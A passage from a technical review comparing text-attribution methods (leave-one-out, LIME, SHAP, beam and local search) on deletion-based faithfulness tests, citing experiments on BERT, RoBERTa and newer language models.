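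The answer "superb" is correct and easy to use, but it doesn't show that "moving" would support the same label in most contexts, or that it raises the output from 0.90 to 0.95, because precision depends only on whether the label stays the same. Anchors also become unwieldy near a decision boundary. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicted a high income for one person with a probability of 0.57. The anchor needed nine of the person's twelve attributes, so it would apply to almost nobody else. They suggest that a linear explanation may be more useful in such cases, even though readers may still generalise it incorrectly.

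### Ranks without magnitudes

Beam search returns an order, and Parallel Local Search and Anchors return sets, so none of them shows how much more important one word is than another. In the example, beam search gives scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 before any shift. The gap between "superb" and "film" is the same as the gap between "moving" and "the" only because the scores come from numbering the ranks.

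A ranking also has to place one word above another, even when the words are equally important. In the idealised version of "great, superb and beautiful", every order of the three adjectives gets the same test score, so the search has to pick one arbitrarily. The adjectives' Shapley values, by contrast, are equal.

Zhou and Shah acknowledge this limitation but doubt that it currently matters much. They argue that researchers have hardly studied what readers gain from magnitudes, that popular software often displays only the top few words, and that the popular tests don't depend on magnitudes. If tests that account for magnitudes became standard, one could search for the scores that do best on them. This defence is reasonable for someone who wants a few highlighted words, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether a suspicious word raised the output by 0.02 or by 0.40.

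### Each method is best on some test

Methods other than search can also be the best on a particular test. Zhou and Shah prove that leave-one-out gets the best possible score on two published tests. The first records whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. The second measures the rank correlation between the scores and the drops in output when each word is deleted alone. Leave-one-out scores are those drops, so the correlation is always 1.

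The first result depends on the number of classes. With two classes, if any single deletion flips the label, then deleting the word that most lowers the predicted class's probability will flip it. With three classes, it may not. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. One deletion changes them to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and another to 0.38, 0.39 and 0.23. The first causes the larger drop, but only the second changes the label.

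For methods based on weighted regression, the corresponding test is infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It measures how well the scores predict the effect of changes to the input. When the changes are word deletions, the formula is

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i-\big(f(x)-f(x\setminus D)\big)\right)^2\right],$$

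where $D$ is a randomly chosen set of words to delete and $\phi_i$ is the score of word $i$. The sum is the drop that the scores predict, and the expression in the inner brackets is the actual drop. Lower is better. For example, the Shapley values of "superb" and "film" predict that deleting both will lower the output by 0.37. The actual drop is 0.80, so this deletion contributes a squared error of about 0.19 before weighting.

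The definition averages over sets $D$ but lets the evaluator choose how to draw them, and the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on that choice. Yeh and colleagues prove that if $D$ is always a single word, the leave-one-out scores minimise infidelity. If the sets are drawn with the KernelSHAP weights, the Shapley values do. The original definition also allows numerical changes to the input, and as these become very small, the best attribution approaches the gradient.

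The next table compares three attributions of the four-word text. The last column weights the 14 deletions that remove some but not all of the words.

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Correlation with single deletions | Infidelity, single deletions | Infidelity, KernelSHAP weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.043 |
| Shapley values | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
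| Greedy search | 0.25 | 0.63 | no magnitudes | no magnitudes |

In the last column, the Shapley values have the lowest infidelity of all attributions that add up to 0.45, as KernelSHAP requires. The leave-one-out scores don't add up to 0.45. Each method does best in the column where the theory implies it should, although the classifier is the same in every column.

### What a claim to be the best method requires

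Zhou and Shah describe a duality between definitions and tests. Any test can be turned into a method by searching for the attribution that scores best on it. Any method can also be turned into a test, for example by measuring the distance between an attribution and the one the method would return, and the method always gets the best possible score on that test.

So being the best on some test is a trivial achievement. For example, Yeh and colleagues also define a measure of how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. An attribution that never changes, whatever the model or the text, gets the best possible score. They call this solution vacuous and use the measure only alongside infidelity. Since a worthless attribution gets the best score, the measure can't be used by itself to judge quality.

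A claim that one method is best therefore needs a reason for choosing the test other than that the method does well on it. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which conditions we want attributions to satisfy. They are right about the general question, but a specific question, such as how far the output falls when an editor deletes only "moving", has a correct answer whatever conditions we prefer.

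Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) develop this idea into a procedure in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, all three tests require an explanation to describe the model's behaviour accurately, but they check different claims. Highlighting a set of words might mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness checks, or that they are enough to support it, which sufficiency checks. An evaluator has to decide what the explanation claims, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. As many of these choices as possible should be based on how the explanation will be used.

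Shanklin and colleagues' case study is about credit decisions, not text. American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with a form of Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues start from this method and derive a test on which it is optimal. The test resets random groups of factors, such as credit history, to the values of an approved applicant, and measures whether the score improves more when the group contains more of the stated reasons. The lender then has to argue that the test measures what makes a reason principal. The regulations support some of the test's design choices, such as basing the reasons on the factors the model actually scored, but leave others open.

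Another way to avoid this circularity is to test the explainer against information it doesn't have. Zhou and Shah gave training texts random labels, inserted words that revealed the labels, and trained a model on the result. The model could do well only by using the inserted words, so a good attribution should rank them first. The explainer doesn't have the list of inserted words, so it can't search for the ranking that matches it. However, such tests cover only the kinds of reasoning that researchers know how to plant in a model.

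Zhou and Shah would ultimately prefer to judge explanations by whether they measurably help with practical tasks, such as finding a spurious correlation or auditing a model for fairness. That would avoid the need to choose among deletion tests, but it would not show which attribution is most faithful, since the users in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment made better decisions with arbitrary highlights.

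## How the three approaches compare, and whether search exploits single contexts

Leave-one-out, averaging and search all rank the words of a text, so they can be compared on the same classifier. Zhou and Shah did this on film-review sentences with a publicly available RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT. The table gives averages over the test sentences.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
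|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Search maximises the quantity in the last column, so it had to do well there. The size of its lead is more informative. LIME covers 90% of the distance between a random ranking and the search result, even though it makes no use of the test. SHAP covers 80% and leave-one-out covers 65%.

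Nearly all of leave-one-out's deficit is in comprehensiveness, since its sufficiency of 0.040 is close to SHAP's 0.034. Saturation would produce this pattern. Leave-one-out usually ranks some strong word near the top, and keeping that word is enough to preserve the prediction. But it gives low scores to the words that can substitute for the strong one, so the output stays high for several deletions after the strong word is removed.

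Search also did best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately. In the four-word example, no ranking was best on both. These averages suggest that the conflict between the tests is usually small, though they can't show that one ranking is best on both for any particular sentence.

On one graphics card, the search with 100 beams took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. With a single beam it took 0.38 seconds and still scored 0.697, well above LIME. Using more than 10 beams added little. *Normalized AOPC* (2024), which uses beam search to estimate the highest and lowest scores that a ranking can get on a deletion test, found that the estimates settle once the beam size exceeds five. This suggests that a small beam is enough for most purposes, though it doesn't prove that the search has found the true optimum. The paper uses the search only to help evaluate other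 methods, so nobody has to accept the winning ranking as an explanation.

The speed depends on the sentences being short. The maximum number of runs for a greedy search is 380 for 19 words and more than 230,000 for 480 words.

### Longer texts and a fixed budget

Hase and colleagues compared methods on texts of up to 512 tokens from six datasets: film reviews (SST-2), pairs of sentences in which the second may or may not follow from the first (SNLI), and four tasks in which the model reads a document to answer a question or check a claim. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT models with different random seeds and explained 500 texts. Each method could run the model 1,000 times per explanation. The table gives the results in percentage points for LIME, Parallel Local Search and random search, which keeps the best of many random sets.

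| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11 | 2.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| SNLI | 24 | 20.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| FEVER | 279 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
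| MultiRC | 315 | −5.2 | −7.4 | −10.2 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | −16.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Hase and colleagues also tested models they retrained on texts with missing words, and the results were similar. Across both kinds of model, excluding SST-2, Parallel Local Search had the best comprehensiveness in nine of ten comparisons, seven of them statistically significant. LIME was the best of the scoring methods. It beat random search on comprehensiveness in seven of ten comparisons, but random search beat it on sufficiency in nine of ten.

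Random search's success on sufficiency is better evidence about the test than about LIME. Many different sets of words must be enough to keep the prediction, or random guesses would not find one so often. Comprehensiveness is harder to satisfy by luck because the set has to include all the words that could support the prediction, and random guesses are unlikely to find them all in a long document. LIME has an advantage there because its samples give it information about every word.

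Hase and colleagues could check every possible set of tokens for the SST-2 texts, which were the 500 shortest in the test data. Parallel Local Search matched the best possible sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness. Random search was only 0.18 points short on comprehensiveness. A text of ten tokens has 252 sets of five, so 1,000 random draws will include the best one about 98% of the time. A better search method than random draws matters only for longer texts. On FEVER, Parallel Local Search was still improving when it reached its limit of 1,000 passes, while random search had levelled off.

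Not every search did well. Anchors has a different target, words that keep the predicted label across many altered texts, and it scored far below LIME on comprehensiveness for every dataset. Hase and colleagues also tried a hybrid, Ordered Search, which uses a quarter of its budget to run LIME and then tests sets in the order given by LIME's scores. Overall, it did about as well as random search.

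The tests average over four proportions of words to keep or remove, and the budgets were equal for each proportion but not in total. LIME produces one ranking from its 1,000 passes and can cut it at all four proportions. A search for sets has to start again at each one, so it used 4,000 passes. Hase and colleagues also made the totals equal by giving the searches 250 passes for each proportion. Search was still better in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME in eight, with no significant difference in the last.

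LIME therefore does better at small budgets only in some settings. Seven of its eight wins were on comprehensiveness, and all eight were on the four datasets with longer documents. On SST-2 and SNLI, search won every comparison even with the smaller budget. Hase and colleagues suggest using LIME when the budget is small, the reader wants explanations at several lengths, and comprehensiveness is the target.

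The running times show the same trade-off. For the longest documents, 500 explanations took 2.5 hours with LIME, 5 hours with Parallel Local Search and 17 hours with Anchors. That is 18 seconds per text for LIME and 36 seconds for Parallel Local Search at one proportion. Searching at all four proportions would take almost two and a half minutes per text.

### Leave-one-out and averaging on newer models

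The BERT and RoBERTa models in these comparisons date from 2018 and 2019 and have little more than 100 million parameters each, which is very small by current standards. They classify text rather than generate it.

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP on a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each of several listed options instead of writing an answer. The main comparison used a 0.8-billion-parameter model on 100 inputs. Some inputs were sentence pairs from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that justify each label. The others were invented notes about emergency patients, which the model had to sort by urgency. Each task had a three-option version and a yes-or-no version.

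| Task | Comprehensiveness: leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Sufficiency: leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.260 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.466 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.203 |
| Patient notes, three options | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.059 | −0.022 | −0.065 |
| Patient notes, yes or no | 0.382 | 0.455 | 0.422 | 0.013 | −0.096 | −0.108 |

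Both averaging methods beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness in every row. They also did better on the area under the curve of the model's output as the top-ranked words are removed one by one, where lower is better. On the sentence pairs with three options, this area was 0.197 for KernelSHAP, 0.238 for LIME and 0.320 for leave-one-out. Delaunay says that the averaging methods also have consistently better sufficiency, but leave-one-out beats LIME in both rows for sentence pairs.

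Leave-one-out also did best at finding the words that people would expect. Delaunay had planted clinical warning signs, such as very low blood pressure, in the patient notes. With three options, 55% of leave-one-out's top words fell in the sentences containing these signs, compared with 50% for LIME, 48% for KernelSHAP and 33% for a random ranking. One note describes a woman who "presents to the emergency department" and has been having a seizure for over five minutes. KernelSHAP gave "emergency" a score of 0.22, close to the 0.27 it gave "seizing", while leave-one-out gave "emergency" 0.03. The word may well push the model towards "urgent" when most of the other words are missing, but it makes little difference in the full note, where the seizure is already enough to show urgency.

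A variant of KernelSHAP that uses log-odds instead of probabilities is another example of a method doing best on a test that resembles it. It was significantly better than ordinary KernelSHAP when Delaunay measured comprehensiveness in log-odds, but the two did not differ significantly when Delaunay used probabilities.

A KernelSHAP explanation with 512 fragments took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models of this kind. Delaunay estimates that the same explanation would take 4 to 41 minutes with an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out each answer. Slow generation would slow search just as much.

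*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) applies averaging over replacement words to eight text-generating models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Its score compares the probability of the model's response under the actual prompt with the response's average probability over all possible replacements for one token. The method calculates the likelihood of each replacement from the probabilities of the model under study, rather than from BERT as input marginalization does. It therefore requires access to those probabilities, which many paid interfaces don't provide.

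One of their cases shows how to check such a score by editing the prompt. The prompt contained a paragraph labelled "Passage" and a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. A Llama model gave the right year in a muddled reply, and the second half of "Passage" got a negative score, meaning that other tokens would have made this reply more likely. The model's preferred replacement turned "Passage" towards "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the reply became coherent. The demonstration is useful, but one successful edit doesn't show how the method compares with leave-one-out or LIME.

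Delaunay's results support the view that averaging beats leave-one-out on comprehensiveness for newer models too. Delaunay did not test a search method, so the results don't show whether search keeps the lead it had on BERT and RoBERTa.

### The charge against search

Search beats averaging on the tests that it optimises, but it may do so by ranking words highly for their effect in a single odd fragment, as happened with "film" in the four-word example. Averaging over many fragments dampens such effects.

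One fragment adds little to the score of a longer text. With 19 words, the test averages 20 steps, so a fragment whose output is 0.70 too low adds only 0.035 to comprehensiveness. But search led LIME by only 0.071, so two such fragments per sentence would account for nearly all of the lead, and the search has more than half a million fragments to choose from. The size of the lead is therefore no evidence that the search ranks words better in any sense a reader would care about.

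De Cao and colleagues raised a related objection, which Hase and colleagues discuss. Suppose a model decides whether a string of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer "more 8s" would return a single 8, even though the model has to count all the 8s and 1s to reach that answer. So the model may have used a digit even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

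Hase and colleagues reply that the problem is the search's target, not searching itself. They say anyone dissatisfied with the best solution should define precisely what it means for a model to use a word, then search for words that fit that definition. This is correct, but the definition is the hard part. The complaint also applies mainly to searches that maximise sufficiency alone. For the string 8, 8, 8, 1, 1, removing one 8 changes the answer, so a ranking that also counts comprehensiveness would put all the 8s ahead of the 1s.

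De Cao's example uses a perfectly regular model, but the criticism about single fragments concerns irregular ones. Zhou and Shah investigated that criticism with several checks on their RoBERTa model.

### Tests that the search did not optimise

If the search merely exploited the formula for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, its rankings should do badly on other tests. Zhou and Shah used four other tests, including the two on which leave-one-out is bound to do best. The table shows three of the four.

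| Method | Label changes after one removal (higher is better) | Share removed before the label changes (lower is better) | Correlation with single deletions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Random ranking | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

The fourth test adds words to an empty text, from the least important to the most important, and measures how steadily the output rises. The random ranking scored highest, at 0.599, compared with 0.423 for search and 0.342 for LIME. Zhou and Shah attribute this to a flaw in the test. Rankings put words that count against the prediction at the bottom, so with a good ranking the test adds those words first, and the output falls before it rises. Better rankings make this initial fall deeper.

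Search scores best on one of the three usable tests, and LIME beats it on the other two. Optimizing for its target clearly hasn't made search do badly on everything else. But we can't tell from these tests whether search exploits odd fragments, because the test where it scores best uses the same fragments as comprehensiveness.

The four-word example shows the problem. Here, an output of exactly 0.50 counts as positive. Under the natural ranking, "superb, moving, film, the", the output never falls below 0.50 as words are removed, so the label never changes and the second test gives the worst possible result. Under the search ranking, "superb, film, moving, the", removing the two top-ranked words leaves "the moving", which returns 0.15 and changes the label. The search ranking wins this supposedly separate test because of that odd fragment's low output.

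The correlation with single deletions is a more independent measure, because it uses texts that lack only one word, and most of those texts are not part of the search target. LIME scores higher than search on this measure. This is at most weak evidence that search exploits single contexts, because two rankings can differ in how well they reflect single deletions even if neither depends on odd fragments.

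### Noise in the ranks

To test directly for fragile effects, Zhou and Shah added normally distributed noise to every word's rank, sorted the words again and recomputed the tests. If a word owes its rank to one fragment, a slight change in the order should remove that fragment from the test and the score should collapse. They raised the standard deviation of the noise in steps to 4, where two neighbouring words swap places about 43% of the time and words five ranks apart about 19%.

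All methods got worse as noise increased. Search worsened slightly faster than the others on comprehensiveness and on the share of words removed before the label changes, and at about the same rate on the remaining tests. It kept its lead on the target tests even at the highest noise level. Zhou and Shah conclude that search exploits the model only slightly, if at all.

The four-word example suggests that the check can detect exploitation. The search ranking starts with a difference score of 0.25 and the natural ranking with 0.19. Averaged over the three possible swaps of two neighbours, the search ranking drops to 0.17 and the natural ranking rises to 0.20, so the search ranking falls behind. Nothing like that happened with RoBERTa, which is fairly good evidence that most of the search's lead there doesn't depend on a few exact fragments.

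We would expect a slightly faster decline even if the search did not exploit single contexts. The best ranking can only stay level or get worse when its order changes, while a mediocre one can improve by chance, as the natural ranking does above. Zhou and Shah make a similar point about methods that start with better scores.

The check is still indirect, because it measures how a whole ranking responds to noise, averaged over many sentences. A few words per hundred explanations could rank where they do because of unusual fragments without visibly affecting the average. Swaps also don't always remove the fragment. If "superb" and "film" change places, removing both still leaves "the moving".

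### Agreement with word-level sentiment

In an appendix, Zhou and Shah tested the methods differently, by comparing their scores with people's ratings of the sentiment of each word in the dataset, from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). They assume that an accurate sentiment classifier should rely mainly on words with strong sentiment, so a method that picked up one-off effects would give high scores to words with little sentiment. LIME's scores had the highest rank correlation with the ratings and search's had the second highest, though no method matched the ratings very closely.

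This check would catch the high rank of the neutral word "film". But it measures plausibility, so the result makes widespread exploitation less likely only if the classifier works the way people expect.

### Recovering planted words

Planting words gives a better idea of the right answer. In Zhou and Shah's experiment with random labels, only the planted clues revealed the label. There were three kinds of clue. Short additions put one word, such as "excellent" or "terrible", at the start or end of the text. Long additions put a sentence there, such as "Surely recommend it!" Replacements changed common words throughout the text, for example turning any article into "the" in positive texts and "a" in negative ones. Both labels had clues in the symmetric version, but only positive texts had them in the asymmetric version.

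The table gives the precision of each method. If a text has five clue words, precision is the share of the five top-ranked words that are clues.

| Method | Short, symmetric | Short, asymmetric | Long, symmetric | Long, asymmetric | Replacement, symmetric | Replacement, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
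| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Search has the best precision on asymmetric long additions, at 0.92. Zhou and Shah's explanation is that deleting the added sentence from a positive text leaves a text without clues, which is what a negative text looks like in that version. In the other cases, deletion doesn't produce a text of the opposite class. For instance, deleting "the" from a sentence doesn't turn it into "a". In these cases, search has lower precision than LIME on symmetric long additions and lower precision than SHAP on both kinds of replacement.

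Even on asymmetric long additions, the result is mixed. Zhou and Shah also recorded how far down the ranking the last clue word appeared. On average it was 38% of the way down for search and 32% for LIME, so LIME was better at finding all the clue words.

Search didn't do much worse than averaging here, which suggests that it doesn't regularly promote irrelevant words. But these models learned to rely on a few strong clues, and nothing in their training encouraged them to respond to anything else, so search may find fewer odd fragments to exploit in them than in a classifier trained on real reviews. Low precision also doesn't always mean that an attribution is wrong. If a model recognised "A total waste of time." from "waste" alone, an attribution that ranked "of" low would be right.

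Delaunay planted rules by instructing the models rather than retraining them. He told each model to treat a routine patient note as an emergency if the note contained code words such as "velvet" or "cobalt". He then checked whether each method ranked the code words first, counting only cases in which the model had obeyed the rule. The cases come from four models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

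| Rule | Cases | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Either of two words | 28 | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Any of three words | 28 | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| Both of two words | 26 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

Redundancy is the hard case for leave-one-out, as expected from the account of saturation. LIME's failure with three redundant words is more surprising. When any one of the three is enough, a word has an effect only in fragments that lack the other two. This rarely happens in nearly complete texts, which LIME weights more heavily, whereas KernelSHAP gives nearly empty texts the same weight as nearly complete ones. This difference in weighting probably explains the gap between the two methods.

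In an idealised case where the output is 1 if any of the three code words is present and 0 otherwise, the best ranking puts all three first. A sufficiently wide beam should find this ranking, but a greedy search might not. After it has chosen one code word, adding a second gives the same score as adding an irrelevant word, because the third still supports the prediction by itself. Greedy search can therefore make mistakes on texts like these even when the model has no odd fragments.

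### Measuring how often a word has an effect

None of Zhou and Shah's checks looks at the quantity in dispute, which is how consistently a top-ranked word affects the output. One could measure it directly:

1. Take the top few words of an explanation.
2. For each word, draw a number of random partial contexts from the rest of the text.
3. Run the model on each context with and without the word, and record the difference.
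4. Compare the spread of these differences with the word's effect in the fragments that the search used to rank it.

The four-word example is short enough to use every partial context.

| Search rank | Word | Contexts with an effect | Smallest contribution | Largest contribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | 8 of 8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.338 |
| 2 | film | 1 of 8 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.088 |
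| 3 | moving | 8 of 8 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.113 |
| 4 | the | 1 of 8 | −0.70 | 0.00 | −0.088 |

"Film" ranks second, with a mean of 0.088, but it has an effect in only one of its eight contexts. The mean alone does not show this, since it is not far below the 0.113 for "moving".

In a 19-word sentence, each word has 262,144 partial contexts, so one has to sample them. Testing the top three words in thirty contexts each takes 180 model runs, fewer than the greedy search. A word that matters in one context in eight would show an effect at least once in 98% of such samples, but a word that matters in only one context would almost certainly show none, even if the search had found a large effect for it.

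Real models need a threshold, because nearly every deletion changes the output a little. Randomly chosen contexts are mostly broken text, and a word's effect might be consistent in fragments that resemble real sentences but erratic in the rest, so it would be sensible to measure contexts with few missing words separately.

An effect that appears in few contexts isn't necessarily a fluke, either. Suppose a model calls a note urgent only if three particular words occur together. Each word then has an effect in only a quarter of the partial contexts, those that contain the other two. To distinguish this case from "film", one has to look at which contexts show the effect. Deleting any one of the three words from the full text changes the decision, because the other two are present there. "Film" has an effect only in "the moving", and deleting it from the full text changes nothing.

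The same measurements on LIME's top words would provide a comparison. The most useful words to compare are those that the search ranks high and LIME ranks low. If they had an effect in far fewer contexts than the words they displaced, this would confirm that the search exploits single contexts. If they were about as consistent, the search's better scores would come from something other than odd fragments, such as a better ordering of words that do matter.

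## Whether deletion tests measure faithfulness

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on the model's outputs for texts with words missing. The classifiers compared so far mostly learned from complete reviews and documents, so many of the texts in these tests are out of distribution. For a 19-word sentence, only the first few deletion steps leave a text that resembles the training data.

The attribution methods also run the model on broken text, so one odd output can distort both an attribution and its score. In the four-word example, the output for "the moving" puts "film" second in the search ranking and also gives that ranking the best comprehensiveness. When the same error affects a method and a test, their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

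### Two arguments against broken text

The usual objection to deletion tests is that deleting a word both removes information and makes the text less like the training data, so nobody can tell how much each effect contributes to a fall in the output. Hase and colleagues credit the most concrete version of this argument to Hooker and colleagues, but they don't think it is strong enough. They say there is no doubt about what caused the fall for a single trained model, because the words changed and then the output changed. Asking what the output would have been if the remaining text had been familiar means asking about another model with different training data.

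Their own argument starts from readers' expectation that an attribution shows how the model has learned to treat words as evidence. But if the training data contain nothing like a fragment, they can't have determined the model's output for it. The output depends instead on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and settings that the designer chose for other reasons.

Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. An explanation that replaces a word with a mask token scores it as the model's output for the word minus its output for the mask token alone. The sentiment training never included that token, so one training run might return 0.50 for it and another 0.80. If both return 0.95 for "superb", the word scores 0.45 in the first run and 0.15 in the second, although both runs learned the same thing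 about it. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

This argument doesn't show that the scores are wrong about the particular model. An auditor might want to know about the model's accidental behaviour, since users also send short or garbled messages. But the scores would mislead someone who wants to know what the model learned from its data, and a good result on a deletion test wouldn't reveal the problem.

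Averaging is most affected by a distortion common to broken text in general, and drawing more samples doesn't remove it. Search is more vulnerable to rare, extreme outputs. Leave-one-out is the least exposed to either problem, but a deletion test still scores its ranking on heavily broken text.

### Confident answers to meaningless questions

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied how far a text can shrink before the prediction changes. In a procedure called input reduction, they repeatedly removed the least important word as long as the prediction stayed the same, using beam search to help find the shortest remaining texts.

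A question-answering model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the right answer with 0.78 confidence. Input reduction shortened the question to "did", and the model gave the same answer with 0.91 confidence. Questions in this dataset shrank to 2.3 words on average. People who saw the reduced questions scored 31.7 out of 100, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the full ones. They preferred the reduced questions to randomly shortened ones only 53.7% of the time.

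These results most weaken the case for searches that maximise sufficiency. By that test, "did" scores better than a perfect explanation, because its shortfall is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13 rather than zero. Input reduction searches for a small set of words that preserves the prediction, so other searches with that target should find similar remnants. Adding comprehensiveness to the target should help, because removing "did" from the full question probably changes little.

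Leave-one-out can reveal some of this behaviour. Another question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. "Broncos" scored as the least important word, and the model's confidence stayed near 0.9 without it, although a reader could no longer tell which team the question meant. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, since the low score correctly shows that the model does not use the word. But leave-one-out does not detect the behaviour when it begins only after several deletions.

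A remnant that means nothing to people can still reflect something the model learned. Feng and colleagues took 50 reduced inputs for each of the three labels in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and gave them to a model with a different architecture. It made the same prediction as the original model on 81.3% of them, which would be surprising if the outputs depended mainly on random starting weights. SNLI is known to contain accidental cues that let a model guess the label from the second sentence alone, so a single word such as "dancing" may be a cue that both models learned from the data. If so, a faithful explanation should report that word, even if it makes no sense to people. *Normalized AOPC* likewise holds that a faithfulness test should not be rejected merely because people find its inputs nonsensical.

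### How much each replacement rule disturbs a model

To compare replacement rules, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of SNLI and SST-2, varying the random seed. They measured the models' accuracy after removing the same random 20, 50 or 80% of tokens under each rule, so any difference in accuracy between rules had to come from what replaced the tokens.

Blocked attention positions and mask tokens worked best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT, and plain deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa. Zhou and Shah's main comparison of search with LIME and leave-one-out used plain deletion with a RoBERTa model and similar film reviews, so this distortion probably affected that comparison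 too.

Averaging over sampled words did worst, often by more than 10 points, although it produces the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution, but it may have another cause here. If half the words of a favourable review are missing, a language model may fill the gaps with criticism. A classifier that then returns "negative" has classified a normal text correctly but still counts as wrong. The result is a good reason not to use sampled words when many words are missing, but it doesn't show that the resulting texts are out-of-distribution for the classifier.

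The experiment has little bearing on leave-one-out, because even its mildest condition removes a fifth of the text. The choice of rule matters more for averaging, search and the tests.

### Training on texts with missing words

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to make fragments part of the training data. For each text in a batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens and has the same label. They call this counterfactual training. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. When they removed random tokens from SNLI texts, the new BERT models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the differences between replacement rules almost disappeared. (They didn't train with sampled words, which would have been too expensive.)

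The explanation scores, however, got worse. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for random search and Parallel Local Search.

| Dataset | Random search: ordinary model | Trained on fragments | Local search: ordinary model | Trained on fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.4 | 84.6 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 55.8 | 31.6 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| FEVER | 32.5 | 18.8 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
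| MultiRC | 35.3 | 22.2 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.8 | 26.5 | 56.3 | 38.7 |

On BoolQ, the score for random search fell by 24 points. Its sufficiency on SNLI also worsened, by 17 points.

Hase and colleagues still prefer the models with lower scores. They argue that when fragments are unfamiliar, it is easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1, so the higher scores partly reflect behaviour that nobody intended to train. Suppose that training on fragments changed only the invented classifier's output for "the moving", from 0.15 to 0.85. The best possible comprehensiveness would fall from 0.36 to 0.29, losing only what the odd output for that fragment had added. But the best ranking would describe the classifier better, with "moving" back above "film".

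Part of the fall in comprehensiveness may instead occur because a model trained on fragments can make better use of the words that remain, so it depends less on any particular few. The lower score is then accurate, but it describes the new model rather than the original. Counterfactual training therefore has to happen before a model goes into use and can't correct the explanations of an existing one. Users also can't apply it to a model they can reach only through a paid interface. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it may not remove all influence of the random seed.

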